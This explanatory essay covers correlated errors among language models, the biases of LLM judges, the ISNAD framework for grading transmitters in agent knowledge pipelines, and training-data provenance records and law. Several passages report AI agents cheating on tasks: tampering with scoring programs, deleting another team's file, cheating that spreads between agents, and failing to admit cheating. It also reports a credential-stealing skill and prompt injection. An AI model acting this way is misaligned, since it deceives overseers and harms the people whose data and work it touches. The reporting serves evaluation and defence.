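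On all ten benchmarks the researchers tried, pairs of models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer mistakes, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Even a correlation of −0.22 is weak. It accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between pairs, so the measure can help someone choose among many models but gives little information about any particular pair. Once the researchers had allowed for structure, models whose answers differed more in meaning shared no fewer mistakes.

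### Putting models to a vote

Models can all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. On 160 of the questions, every model was wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these, and 36 did on six more. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, about 23 percent of them, on average, would have chosen the most popular one.

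*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors. They probably contributed, but a vote can also do worse than its best member simply because the other members are weaker. To identify the best model, a user needs some questions whose answers are already known.

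The researchers also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which they take to mean that the group as a whole knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### Models that grade their relatives

Developers often use one model's answers to grade another's. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect is stronger for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge also underrates models better than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are mistaken.

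The table works through an invented case in which the judge is right on 80 percent of questions.

| Model under test | True accuracy | Both wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker and unrelated | 70% | 15% | 60% | 74% |
| Weaker and related | 70% | 15% | 95% | 79% |
| Stronger and unrelated | 90% | 8% | 60% | 83% |

The weaker related model appears to be only 4 points behind the best model but is really 20 points behind. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to correct the scores separately for each pair of judge and graded model.

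Adding judges may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of judging panels, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula for the effective number of witnesses, nine judges count as two if their correlation is about 0.44, which is lower than the correlation in the résumé ratings.

### Pooling several teachers' answers

A developer without an answer key might ask three teacher models the same questions and train a student only on the answers they all give. Suppose each teacher is right 80 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If the teachers are independent, they agree on 52 percent of the questions, and 1.5 percent of the answers the developer keeps are wrong. Now suppose they all repeat a common source, also right 80 percent of the time, on 60 percent of the questions and answer the rest independently.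 They then agree on 81 percent, and 15 percent of the kept answers are wrong. The developer gets more data with ten times the error rate, and may take the high rate of agreement as a sign of quality.

If the developer skips the agreement check and trains on all the teachers' answers, the student sees any shared mistake three times. Manuscript editors avoid similar double counting by discarding derived copies before they count readings. A developer could likewise count teachers from one family as one when looking for a consensus. This would not be enough by itself, because Kim and colleagues found that good models from different companies also share many errors.

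### Where diversity still helps

Partial independence is still useful. Tieman and Markou examined all 501,942 possible groups of five among their 38 models and picked the 200 most diverse by their measure for each benchmark. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more accurate than the other groups'.

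The gain is small partly because the available models differ little from one another. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar training data and distillation between models have made them alike, but they did not test this.

Using different models matters more when each one makes a separate decision about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20 percent. With 20 unrelated rankings it would be 0.3 percent, so the 20 firms gave applicants about as many chances as five or six firms with unrelated rankings would. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case even independent firms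 should have rejected them.

Goldman's condition suggests that a second opinion counts for more if the second model can detect when the first is wrong. For example, it could run code that the first model only read, or look up the original document when the first answered from memory. Even two models from the same family can then provide some independent support, as long as the second reports what it finds and doesn't defer to the first.

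Disagreement is informative even between closely related models. If two of them give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so a person can check that question first. Questions they agree on still need some checking, because a shared mistake there would go unnoticed.

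## Does grading each transmitter work in a pipeline of AI agents?

AI agents now write and maintain some knowledge bases. A program extracts text from a document, a model turns the text into an article, and another model reads several articles to answer a question. Any step can lose or invent information, and a second model checking the answer may miss the error because models share many mistakes. In July 2026 Raja, an independent researcher, proposed grading every program and model that handles a claim, as hadith critics graded human transmitters. He calls the framework ISNAD and has released it as free software.

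### How a claim gets its grade

The framework keeps a register of transmitters, which can be documents, extraction programs, models or people. Each is graded reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, or is still ungraded. Raja prefers grades to percentages because decimals suggest a precision that the evidence rarely supports. A transmitter has a separate grade for each subject, so a model could be reliable on historical dates and weak on quantum mechanics. Test results, audits of past claims, contradictions and human verdicts can all change a grade. Raja leaves the exact thresholds to whoever runs the system.

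For each claim, the software lists the chain of transmitters in order. If a step is missing, the chain counts as weak, however good the rest of it is. Otherwise the chain gets the grade of its least reliable transmitter.

Raja makes an exception for steps that can repair text. A program that extracts or shortens a document can only lose information, so the strict rule applies to it. A model that rewrites the text may be able to fix earlier mistakes, such as a λ that a scanner has turned into an A, though it can also introduce new ones. Such a model can always lower a chain's grade, but it can raise the grade only if an independent chain supports the repair, and never above the model's own grade. Raja compares this to how hadith scholars often set stricter standards for people who passed on the meaning of a report than for those who repeated its exact words.

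A separate program, the content checker, compares the claim with what is already in the knowledge base. It labels the claim consistent, contradicted or undetermined. The chain's grade and the checker's label together determine what happens to the claim.

| Chain | Consistent | Contradiction | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, and every transmitter is reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
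| Good: complete, but a transmitter is ungraded or only acceptable | Serve with a caveat | Human review | Human review |
| Weak: incomplete, or a transmitter is weak | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Human review |
| Fabricated: a transmitter is rejected | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the bottom row, the software also quarantines the rejected transmitter. This is the only row where the content makes no difference, and Raja intends it partly for sources that use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in their text to manipulate the models that read it.

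Judging transmitters separately from content reduces the risk of circular grading that Brown's work on hadith suggests, but doesn't remove it. Contradictions also count as evidence about a transmitter, so a poor content checker could lower the grade of a transmitter that was right.

Raja's worked example is the claim that a photon, a particle of light, has momentum p = h/λ, where h is Planck's constant and λ is the wavelength. The claim comes from a textbook marked as trusted in the register, and a program with a good record extracted the text. A model then analysed the text and turned it into an article. Both of the model's steps are ungraded because its version changed recently, so the chain is good but not sound.

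The knowledge base already has a page that gives momentum as mass times velocity (p = mv) without specifying when the formula applies. A photon has no mass, so this formula would give it no momentum, and the content checker finds a contradiction. Following the table, the pipeline sends the claim to a person, who sees that each formula is right in its own area of physics and notes this on both pages. Finding the conflict counts in favour of the model's grade.

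The chain's grade made little difference here, because the photon claim would also have gone to a person if the chain had been graded sound. A weak grade would have sent the claim into quarantine, even though it was true. Under the October 2026 release of ISNAD, a single ungraded transmitter makes a chain weak, so the claim would go into quarantine.

In an earlier trial, run without the register, a prototype found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks, and a manual check confirmed that all of them were real. In each one, as in the photon example, both statements were true in their own area. The trial therefore showed that a model can notice such conflicts, but not that it can catch errors.

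### Twenty thousand physics claims

For the main test, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and gave each an invented history that included one of two extraction programs and one of two models. Software then damaged some of the claims at a rate Raja had set for each transmitter. Raja used 30 percent of the claims to calculate the register's grades and the other 14,001 to test the decisions. Raja repeated this ten times, grading each transmitter separately in five subject areas, so each could receive up to 50 grades.

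| Transmitter | Damage rate | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer extraction program | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 cases |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49 cases, weak in one |
| Older extraction program | 18% | None |

The software quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chains contained a rejected transmitter. This shows only that the software follows its rule, which requires quarantining every such claim, though Raja counts it as validation. Most of those claims were probably fine, since at the rates Raja set, between 70 and 84 percent of what passed through the worse model was undamaged, depending on the extraction program. Discarding them all makes sense only if serving a wrong formula is much worse than serving none.

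The register succeeded in identifying the worse model without a starting grade, but it never graded the older extraction program, the least reliable of the four transmitters. Raja explains that this program appeared too rarely in the first 30 percent of the claims to be graded, and that grading each subject separately left even less evidence for each grade. Small samples can also mislead. A transmitter that damages 18 percent of claims has a 14 percent chance of passing ten audits without a fault, while one that damages 2 percent has an 18 percent chance of showing at least one.

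The older program was probably not rare. Raja also writes that the software assigned the extraction programs at random with equal chances, which would have given the older one about half the claims. About 16 percent of all claims were damaged, close to the roughly 17 percent expected with equal shares and well above the 9 percent or so expected without the older program. But if the two models had also had equal shares, the worse one would have put about 7,000 claims into quarantine, not 4,057. Some part of the paper's description is probably wrong, and the register may have missed the older program for a reason other than rarity.

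Under the paper's table, an ungraded transmitter can be part of a good chain, while one that auditors have found to be weak makes its chain weak. The least reliable program in the test was ungraded, so it ranked above a better one that had been caught making mistakes.

The system also could serve only 4.8 percent of the claims in the main comparison. None of these were damaged, compared with 15 to 16 percent in a baseline system that chose claims by a confidence score. A system that serves so few claims should make fewer mistakes, so Raja had planned to compare the two when they served equal shares, from 20 to 90 percent. ISNAD never reached 20 percent, and Raja claims no advantage over the baseline.

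The baseline was a weak comparison anyway. Its confidence score came from surface features of the text, such as whether it contained a formula, and the software calculated the score before damaging the claims. The score could not reflect the damage, so the test doesn't show whether a model's own confidence would be useful.

The content checker was the main obstacle. It compared words and looked for negations, and it couldn't determine whether most real sentences fitted the knowledge base. The table sends such claims to a person unless the chain is sound, so the system could serve little more than the reviewer had time to check. The experiment's simulated reviewer never made a mistake, which may explain the clean record as much as the grades do.

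Changing how quickly transmitters lost their grades didn't solve the problem. In further runs, a more lenient threshold raised the share of claims served from 7.1 to 10 percent, but the number of transmitters graded correctly fell from two to none. Auditing more claims cut the share served from 10 to 5.9 percent, because the rules penalized reliable transmitters too heavily for occasional faults.

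A reader of Raja's paper on Hugging Face asked whether a language model would make a better content checker. The October release of ISNAD reports that a language model caught every error in a set of 60 cases, but in a test closer to the original experiment it judged 39.1 percent of the damaged content consistent. On another collection of model answers, a checker caught 96 percent of those with made-up content but also flagged half of the sound ones. Assigning grades in advance helps a little. It raised the share served from about 5 to about 10 percent, according to ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*, an earlier description of the software.

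### What the planted errors leave out

In the main test, software inserted faults by fixed rules, at the same rate for easy and hard claims. The faults included swapped digits, reversed signs, missing negations and wrong units. A real model makes more mistakes on difficult material, and they are often plausible, such as a cautious finding restated as a certain one. Because no real extraction program or model caused any of the faults, the test can't show how well the register would grade one.

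The test also couldn't assess corroboration, because the physics claims overlapped too little. Raja tested that on sentences from the ordinary and simple English versions of Wikipedia, and from two physics textbooks by different authors. He gave one transmitter a weak grade and checked whether the software upgraded the chain containing it when a matching sentence arrived through another chain. It did for all 603 Wikipedia pairs and all 104 textbook pairs.

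This shows that the software can apply the rule, but not that the upgraded claims were more likely to be true. When Raja inspected a sample of the Wikipedia matches, only 65 percent of the pairs clearly stated the same fact, yet the software had upgraded every pair. The two Wikipedias also aren't independent, since editors often write an article for the simple one by rewording the ordinary version. The textbooks are a better test of independence, but Raja didn't use them to check whether the software would refuse an upgrade when it should. With Wikipedia, it refused in all eight such checks.

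The software checks for shared transmitters, sources and model families before it counts a second chain. It would not detect that two models from different companies had learned the same mistake from the same web pages. A newer check for signs of copying in the text still wrongly flags 37.5 percent of independent agreements, according to the October release of ISNAD.

That release also includes a test on hadith, in which the software graded 575,060 chains. Its grades agreed closely with those from a set of rules based on the ranks that the medieval scholar Ibn Hajar gave to transmitters, scoring 0.871 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The test didn't compare the grades with scholars' verdicts on the hadith, so it doesn't show whether the weakest-link rule picks out authentic reports.

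### When the transmitter is a model

A model can change overnight, unlike a hadith transmitter, whose accuracy might decline with age. Raja therefore treats each new version as a new transmitter with no grade, which is safe but means grading from scratch after every update. A company may also change a model without changing its name or version number, in which case the old grade stays in place. The same problem occurs when a developer asks for the "latest" version of a model, because the software records the grade under the general name. Raja recommends retesting such models on a schedule, whether or not the version appears to have changed.

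A model's reliability depends on the subject at least as much as a hadith transmitter's depended on the choice of teacher. A single grade for mathematics would hide the difference between a model's reliability on school algebra and on open conjectures, but narrower categories leave less evidence for each grade.

But a developer, unlike a hadith critic, can make the transmitter produce more reports. Anyone worried about the older extraction program could have run it on a thousand pages with known contents. Lack of evidence is therefore a much weaker reason to leave a model ungraded than it was for Makhlad ibn Khufaf, who had a single hadith. The hard part is choosing test material that resembles the real work.

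Raja also grades integrity separately from precision, which is the rate of honest mistakes. Integrity here means how well a transmitter resists manipulation, not its moral character. An extraction program, for example, might be graded on whether it keeps hidden instructions away from the model. In the October release, a failure of integrity is permanent, while a transmitter rejected for inaccuracy can requalify. Hadith critics could learn about a person's conduct from those who knew him, but asking a model about its own conduct is a poor substitute. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

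### Measuring whether a model cheats

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a measure that might serve as an integrity grade. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

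*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often 20 models cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little. The large differences are hard to dismiss, and they support grading each version separately. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and Google's newer models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

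These figures may not measure what Raja means by integrity. Gray Swan tests resistance to prompt injection separately, and the newest Gemini models were among the strongest in those tests. A model can therefore be hard for outsiders to manipulate and still cheat more than its rivals, so a register would need at least two integrity grades.

Gray Swan measures what agents do, not the training data they write, so we can only infer whether its figures predict anything about that data. They probably do if the data has to pass an automatic test. Suppose two teacher models each solve 60 of 100 programming problems honestly. On the other 40, one passes the tests by cheating once and the other 25 times. A developer who keeps every passing solution gets 61 from the first teacher, 1.6 percent of them cheats, and 85 from the second, 29 percent of them cheats. The second teacher seems more capable because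 more of its solutions pass.

A history lesson or a translation may offer no test to cheat on, so the cheating rate is much less informative there. A low rate doesn't show that the model knows the subject. A high rate could still matter if the student has the same base model as its teacher, since Dubiński and colleagues found that number lists could pass on a habit of cheating at chess. But they had deliberately given their teacher that habit. To find out whether teachers also pass on ordinary differences in cheating, someone would have to train copies of one student on data from several related teachers with different rates, then test the students.

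An agent's cheating rate when tested alone may not hold when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, and if an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none).

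The weakest-link rule assumes that each transmitter's grade stays the same whatever the previous one passed to it. In Vaid's experiments, one cheating agent would lower the integrity of those after it, which is a serious problem for the rule. Quarantining the bad work would help only if the other agents couldn't read it, and a register would need to record how a model behaves both alone and after seeing another agent cheat.

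The alternative is to limit the damage an untrustworthy transmitter can do. Agents argued about this in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, months before Raja's paper. An agent called Rufio had scanned 286 downloadable skills, which are files of instructions and code that give agents new abilities. One of them, disguised as a weather tool, stole passwords and other credentials. Another agent, eudaemon_0, proposed that every skill carry an isnad, which The AI Times describes as a record of who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it.

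BornAgainBeardy (2026), in *Moltbook Weekly*, a blog written by an AI agent, called the idea elegant but preferred simpler measures. Each skill would declare what it needs to access, and the system running it would block everything else. A weather tool that could not open the credentials file could not steal the credentials, whoever had vouched for it. Vouching is also easy to fake on a network where dozens of accounts had posted identical lobster emoji at once, as the same blog reports. But blocking access does not stop a skill from giving agents false information, so agents would still need to know who wrote the skill and whether anyone had checked it.

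## What do provenance records reveal about training data?

Someone who downloads a skill or a dataset usually knows only what its publisher chose to record. Even a dataset as small as the Bangla maths one that GPT-5.4 helped to make has a lot to record. The table lists what a later developer would need to know about each step.

| Step | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
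| Collect 1,455 problems with known answers | The source of each problem and answer | If a known answer is wrong, the check keeps wrong solutions and nobody can find out why |
| Have GPT-5.4 write solutions | The exact version, the full prompt and the randomness setting | A prompt may have given the teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, that a related student will pick up |
| Compare final answers | The checking program and the number of attempts per problem | A solution that passed on the ninth attempt looks as good as one that passed on the first |
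| Correct solutions by hand | Each change and who made it | A reader may blame GPT-5.4 for an editor's slip |
| Remove duplicates and unfinished solutions | The removed items | Hard problems may disappear without anyone noticing |
| Train a model on 1,030 solutions | Which ones, how many times, and their share of the training mix | Nobody can estimate how much they influenced the model |

The record also has to stay with the data when others reuse it. Suppose another developer has a second model translate the solutions into Hindi, mixes them with ten other collections and publishes the result. A note that GPT-5.4 wrote some of the data is nearly useless. Each solution needs its own label that lists GPT-5.4 as the writer and the second model as the translator. If GPT-5.4 later turns out to have a recurring flaw, developers can remove its solutions and keep the rest.

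### Records and signatures

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard format for provenance records. A PROV record describes entities (such as a prompt or a dataset), activities (such as a run of GPT-5.4), agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible) and the links between them. In the Bangla case, a run used the problems and the prompt, the run generated the solutions, and the researchers were responsible for the run. A program can follow these links back from a trained model to the original problems. It can also catch some contradictions, such as a run recorded as using a file before the file existed.

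But PROV is only a format. It doesn't require anyone to record the prompt, and a false history can still conform to it. Raja adds that existing provenance systems record who handled a claim but don't grade the handlers' reliability.

Most publishers describe their datasets and models in prose. A data card covers topics such as a dataset's source and how its makers collected it, and a model card covers a model's intended use, performance and limits. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write these cards, notes that model cards often lack complete sections on evaluation and limitations. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), about 67 percent of the models on Hugging Face had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, and the longest had 2.8 million.

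A publisher can also sign a file, such as a dataset or a model's weights. Signing software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and signs it with the publisher's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, attach a signed history to an image, recording or document. This history can include the tool that made the file and later edits. OpenAI uses Content Credentials alongside SynthID, an invisible watermark for images and audio.

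Suppose one of the Bangla solutions contains the line 7 × 8 = 54, and the publisher signs the dataset together with a statement that people wrote all of it. The signature is valid even if both the sum and the statement are false, because it proves only that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file. If a later user corrects 54 to 56, the check fails. A signature is therefore useful for detecting whether someone tampered with a download.

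A signed provenance record can't prove that its history is complete, because the signer decides where the history starts. A person who pastes in ChatGPT's answers and signs them as the author hides a source, much as some hadith transmitters did. Content Credentials can also get lost when someone copies the text or takes a screenshot, so a file without them may still have come from a model.

### What auditors have found

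The first large audits of training data looked at licences, the terms on which others may use a dataset. Checking licences is a good way to test whether basic information survives copying, though not whether the data is accurate. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier project, the Data Provenance Initiative, found many datasets with no clear licence and some that appeared on hosting sites under looser terms than their creators had intended.

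Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 routes from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They examined routes where the dataset, model and application each carried one of three popular licences, which let people reuse the work freely if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8 percent of the models. Only 2.3 percent of datasets and 3.2 percent of models had both the text and a notice, compared with 74 percent of applications. Even when a dataset had both, only 28 percent of the models trained on it kept its notice. People have a legal reason to keep these notices, so records of prompts and filter settings are probably lost even more often.

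Many developers don't name their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1 percent of Hugging Face models declare it in the site's metadata. Even when developers give a name, it may not be enough to identify the dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 dataset names from models' metadata, many without the publishing organisation's name, and could match only 10,193 to a dataset. Audits like these cover only developers who disclose something, and *Don't Trust the Label* acknowledges that these developers may be more or less careful than the others.

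Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a dataset's history from its documentation. *OpenDataArena* (2025) and *Tracing the Roots* (2026) use AI agents that read about a dataset, look for the datasets it came from and repeat the search for each of those. *Tracing the Roots* started from 83 popular datasets and labelled how each was derived from others, for example by keeping the questions and having a stronger model write new answers. But the agents depend on what the datasets' makers wrote, so they can't identify a teacher model that nobody mentioned.

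None of these audits measures how often a dataset's makers name the model that generated it. The closest figures show whether people mention synthetic data at all. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that data tagged as synthetic made up 0.46 percent of Hugging Face and 1.84 percent of Zenodo, a repository for research data. According to the paper, both figures are too low because neither site enforces the tags. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a review of synthetic health data, found that only 25.5 percent of publications described their code and linked to it.

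*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 12,577 statements about AI use in papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Only 2.1 percent mentioned generating synthetic data. Some unrelated papers contained identical statements, which suggests their authors copied them. Fewer than half of the study's participants wanted these statements to name the model, perhaps because they thought the main commercial models were about equally capable. The experiments on subliminal learning give a good reason to name it anyway, since two equally capable teacher models can pass on very different traits.

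### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers must disclose synthetic data, but only in outline. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this requirement also applies to developers who give their models away.

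On the form, the developer states whether it created synthetic data or had someone else create it, and whether the data is text, images or something else. The developer must name any models on the market that generated the data and link to their summaries if they exist. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the developer only has to provide some information about them.

The form doesn't require the prompt, the filter or the amount. Even for the training data as a whole, the developer only has to choose one of three size ranges, the largest being over 10 trillion tokens of text. Maynard, a blogger who compares the summaries, points out that this puts Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the same class as an open model with three billion weights. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data, but a developer can complete the form without revealing whether such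 a model generated a thousandth of the data or half of it.

Two exceptions could allow developers to leave out even more. A synthetic dataset published by someone else belongs in the section on public datasets. There, developers are asked to name large datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 percent of the public data of their type, but not the models that generated them. EngGPT2's developers could therefore list the NVIDIA collection without mentioning Qwen3 or DeepSeek. The form also excludes the use of models to clean or enrich data. A developer might argue that this covers web pages rephrased by a model, although the Commission's own examples involve smaller changes, such as adding text descriptions to images.

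The links between summaries could make up for some of this, because a reader could follow them from a student to its teacher, and then to that teacher's own teachers, until they reach a model without a summary. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a preliminary count from late 2026 by the AI Accountability Lab, lists 46 models with missing summaries, including GPT-OSS, which supplied solutions for *K2-Horizon*. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and developers of models that old have until August 2027 to publish summaries.

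More developers published summaries of their training content once the Commission's AI Office could punish them for not doing so. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, one of them doubtful. Enforcement began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries five days later and 80 by early December.

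The AI Accountability Lab also grades the summaries. Pleias, a small French developer, gets A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's language models get C+ and D+. The section on synthetic and other data is one of OpenAI's better ones, scoring 93 percent for transparency in the lab's *GPT-5.5* assessment, compared with 68 percent for the whole summary. But the form requires so little information about synthetic data that this score is less impressive than it sounds.

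The grades mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form. In its summary for SmolLM3, Hugging Face left out the field for models on the market that were used to generate data, and put the answer in the next field. Blankvoort and colleagues gave that section 60 percent for transparency and zero for usefulness. They also graded a document about Microsoft's Phi-4, though they weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as a public summary. Its answer on whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

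Neither the graders nor the public can compare a summary with the training data. The AI Office has more power to check. It can demand documents, examine models and order changes, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

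California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Generative artificial intelligence*). It requires much less disclosure about synthetic data than the European law does. Developers must publish whether they use synthetic data generation (Proskauer, 2024), but they don't have to name the model that generated the data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", which appears to be enough. The California law is stricter in other ways. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no explicit exemption for trade secrets (Alston & Bird, *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*).

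A label on the text itself would be more useful to a developer who collects web pages. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required companies to put a machine-readable mark in text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Gao reports that companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, and that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on transparency for AI-generated content.

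Provenance marks may eventually help developers filter web text, but text written before the marks were introduced doesn't carry them. In August, OpenAI was still planning to extend its marks to text. People who run open models on their own computers can leave the marks out, and rewriting can erase a watermark. A mark that survives may still not identify the exact model.

### Text without records

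For text without a label, developers have to rely on statistics. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a batch of text on the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. They expect model-written text to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. They measure a sample of human text first, then calculate

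s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f is the list of the batch's three measurements, μ is their average in the human sample, and Σ describes how much they vary there and how far they rise and fall together. With only one measurement, s would be the number of standard deviations from the human average. The program flags a batch if s is above a threshold.

The researchers wanted the program to wrongly flag only 5 percent of human texts. When they set the threshold using the same 15 documents they had used to calculate the human averages, it wrongly flagged 21 percent of encyclopedia, legal and clinical texts. When they used 100 separate documents instead, it wrongly flagged between 4 and 7 percent of every type of text. Most of these texts came from templates, and real contracts or patient notes are likely to vary more.

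The program ranked a small language model's document as more suspicious than a human's 81 to 97 percent of the time. The four models in this test had at most 135 million weights, and the researchers used only 12 documents from each side, so the program may do much worse with text from a current model. In another test, removing suspicious text didn't help a student model, because the student had learned nearly all of the eight planted facts from the unfiltered data. Removing three-quarters of the batches only deleted two or three of the facts.

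Detectors are better at estimating how much of a collection is synthetic than at sorting it. Suppose 240 of 1,000 web pages contain model writing, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the human pages. It flags 192 model-written pages and 38 human ones, 230 in all. If a developer deletes those, 48 model-written pages remain, about 6 percent of what is left. But a developer who knows the detector's error rates can recover the original share exactly:

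(0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.24

The estimate's accuracy depends on the error rates. If the detector really flagged 21 percent of human pages, as SynthSentry did with the badly set threshold, it would flag about 352 pages, and the same calculation would give 40 percent. Error rates can also differ between groups of writers. Myakala and colleagues warn that they did not test writing by non-native speakers, which may use a narrower vocabulary and so look synthetic.

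To measure false alarms, developers need text old enough that people must have written it, such as the early Common Crawl scans that Visokay and colleagues used. Other sources include old versions of Wikipedia articles and the public code that GitHub copied onto film in February 2020 for storage in a disused mine in Svalbard. Developers need to go by the date on which the archive made its copy, because the author of a page can put any date on it. Signatures and hashes can help confirm the archive's date. If a library published the hash of its collection in 2020, anyone can check that nobody has added newer text since.

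An archive from 2020 contains nothing about later events, and people's writing changes, so a detector based on old text may raise more false alarms over time. Old samples are also hard to find for some material. Myakala and colleagues point out that a company's internal documents or a hospital's notes may not include enough text from before generative AI.

### Why records stay incomplete

The program that requests the text already has the teacher's name and the prompt, so recording the name then takes almost no effort. Investigating the text's origin later takes much more work. Myakala and colleagues estimate that running their three small models over a billion tokens would take 155 to 294 days on a single processor core. Better hardware would shorten this a lot, but the result still wouldn't identify the teacher.

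Developers have other reasons to say little. A good filter or data mix can be worth a lot of money, and the Commission left the exact mix out of its form partly to protect trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a teacher's name, which reveals much less about the method. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a developer who names one of those models as a teacher may be admitting to a breach of contract. According to the Commission's notice, disclosing distillation may help companies understand how others have used their models.

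Researchers may worry that disclosing AI use will hurt their reputations. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that simply stating that AI was used can make readers think less of a paper before they learn how the authors checked the output. It cites a study by He and Bu, who found that about 70 percent of journals had policies on AI use but only about 0.1 percent of the papers they examined disclosed using it.

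Vague statements are also safer for developers than precise ones. If a developer names every teacher model, outsiders can test those models for flaws or look for missing names. If it lists only "large language models", as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, outsiders have little to check. A regulator can demand the details in private, which also protects trade secrets, but a developer choosing between two public datasets still has only the published descriptions.
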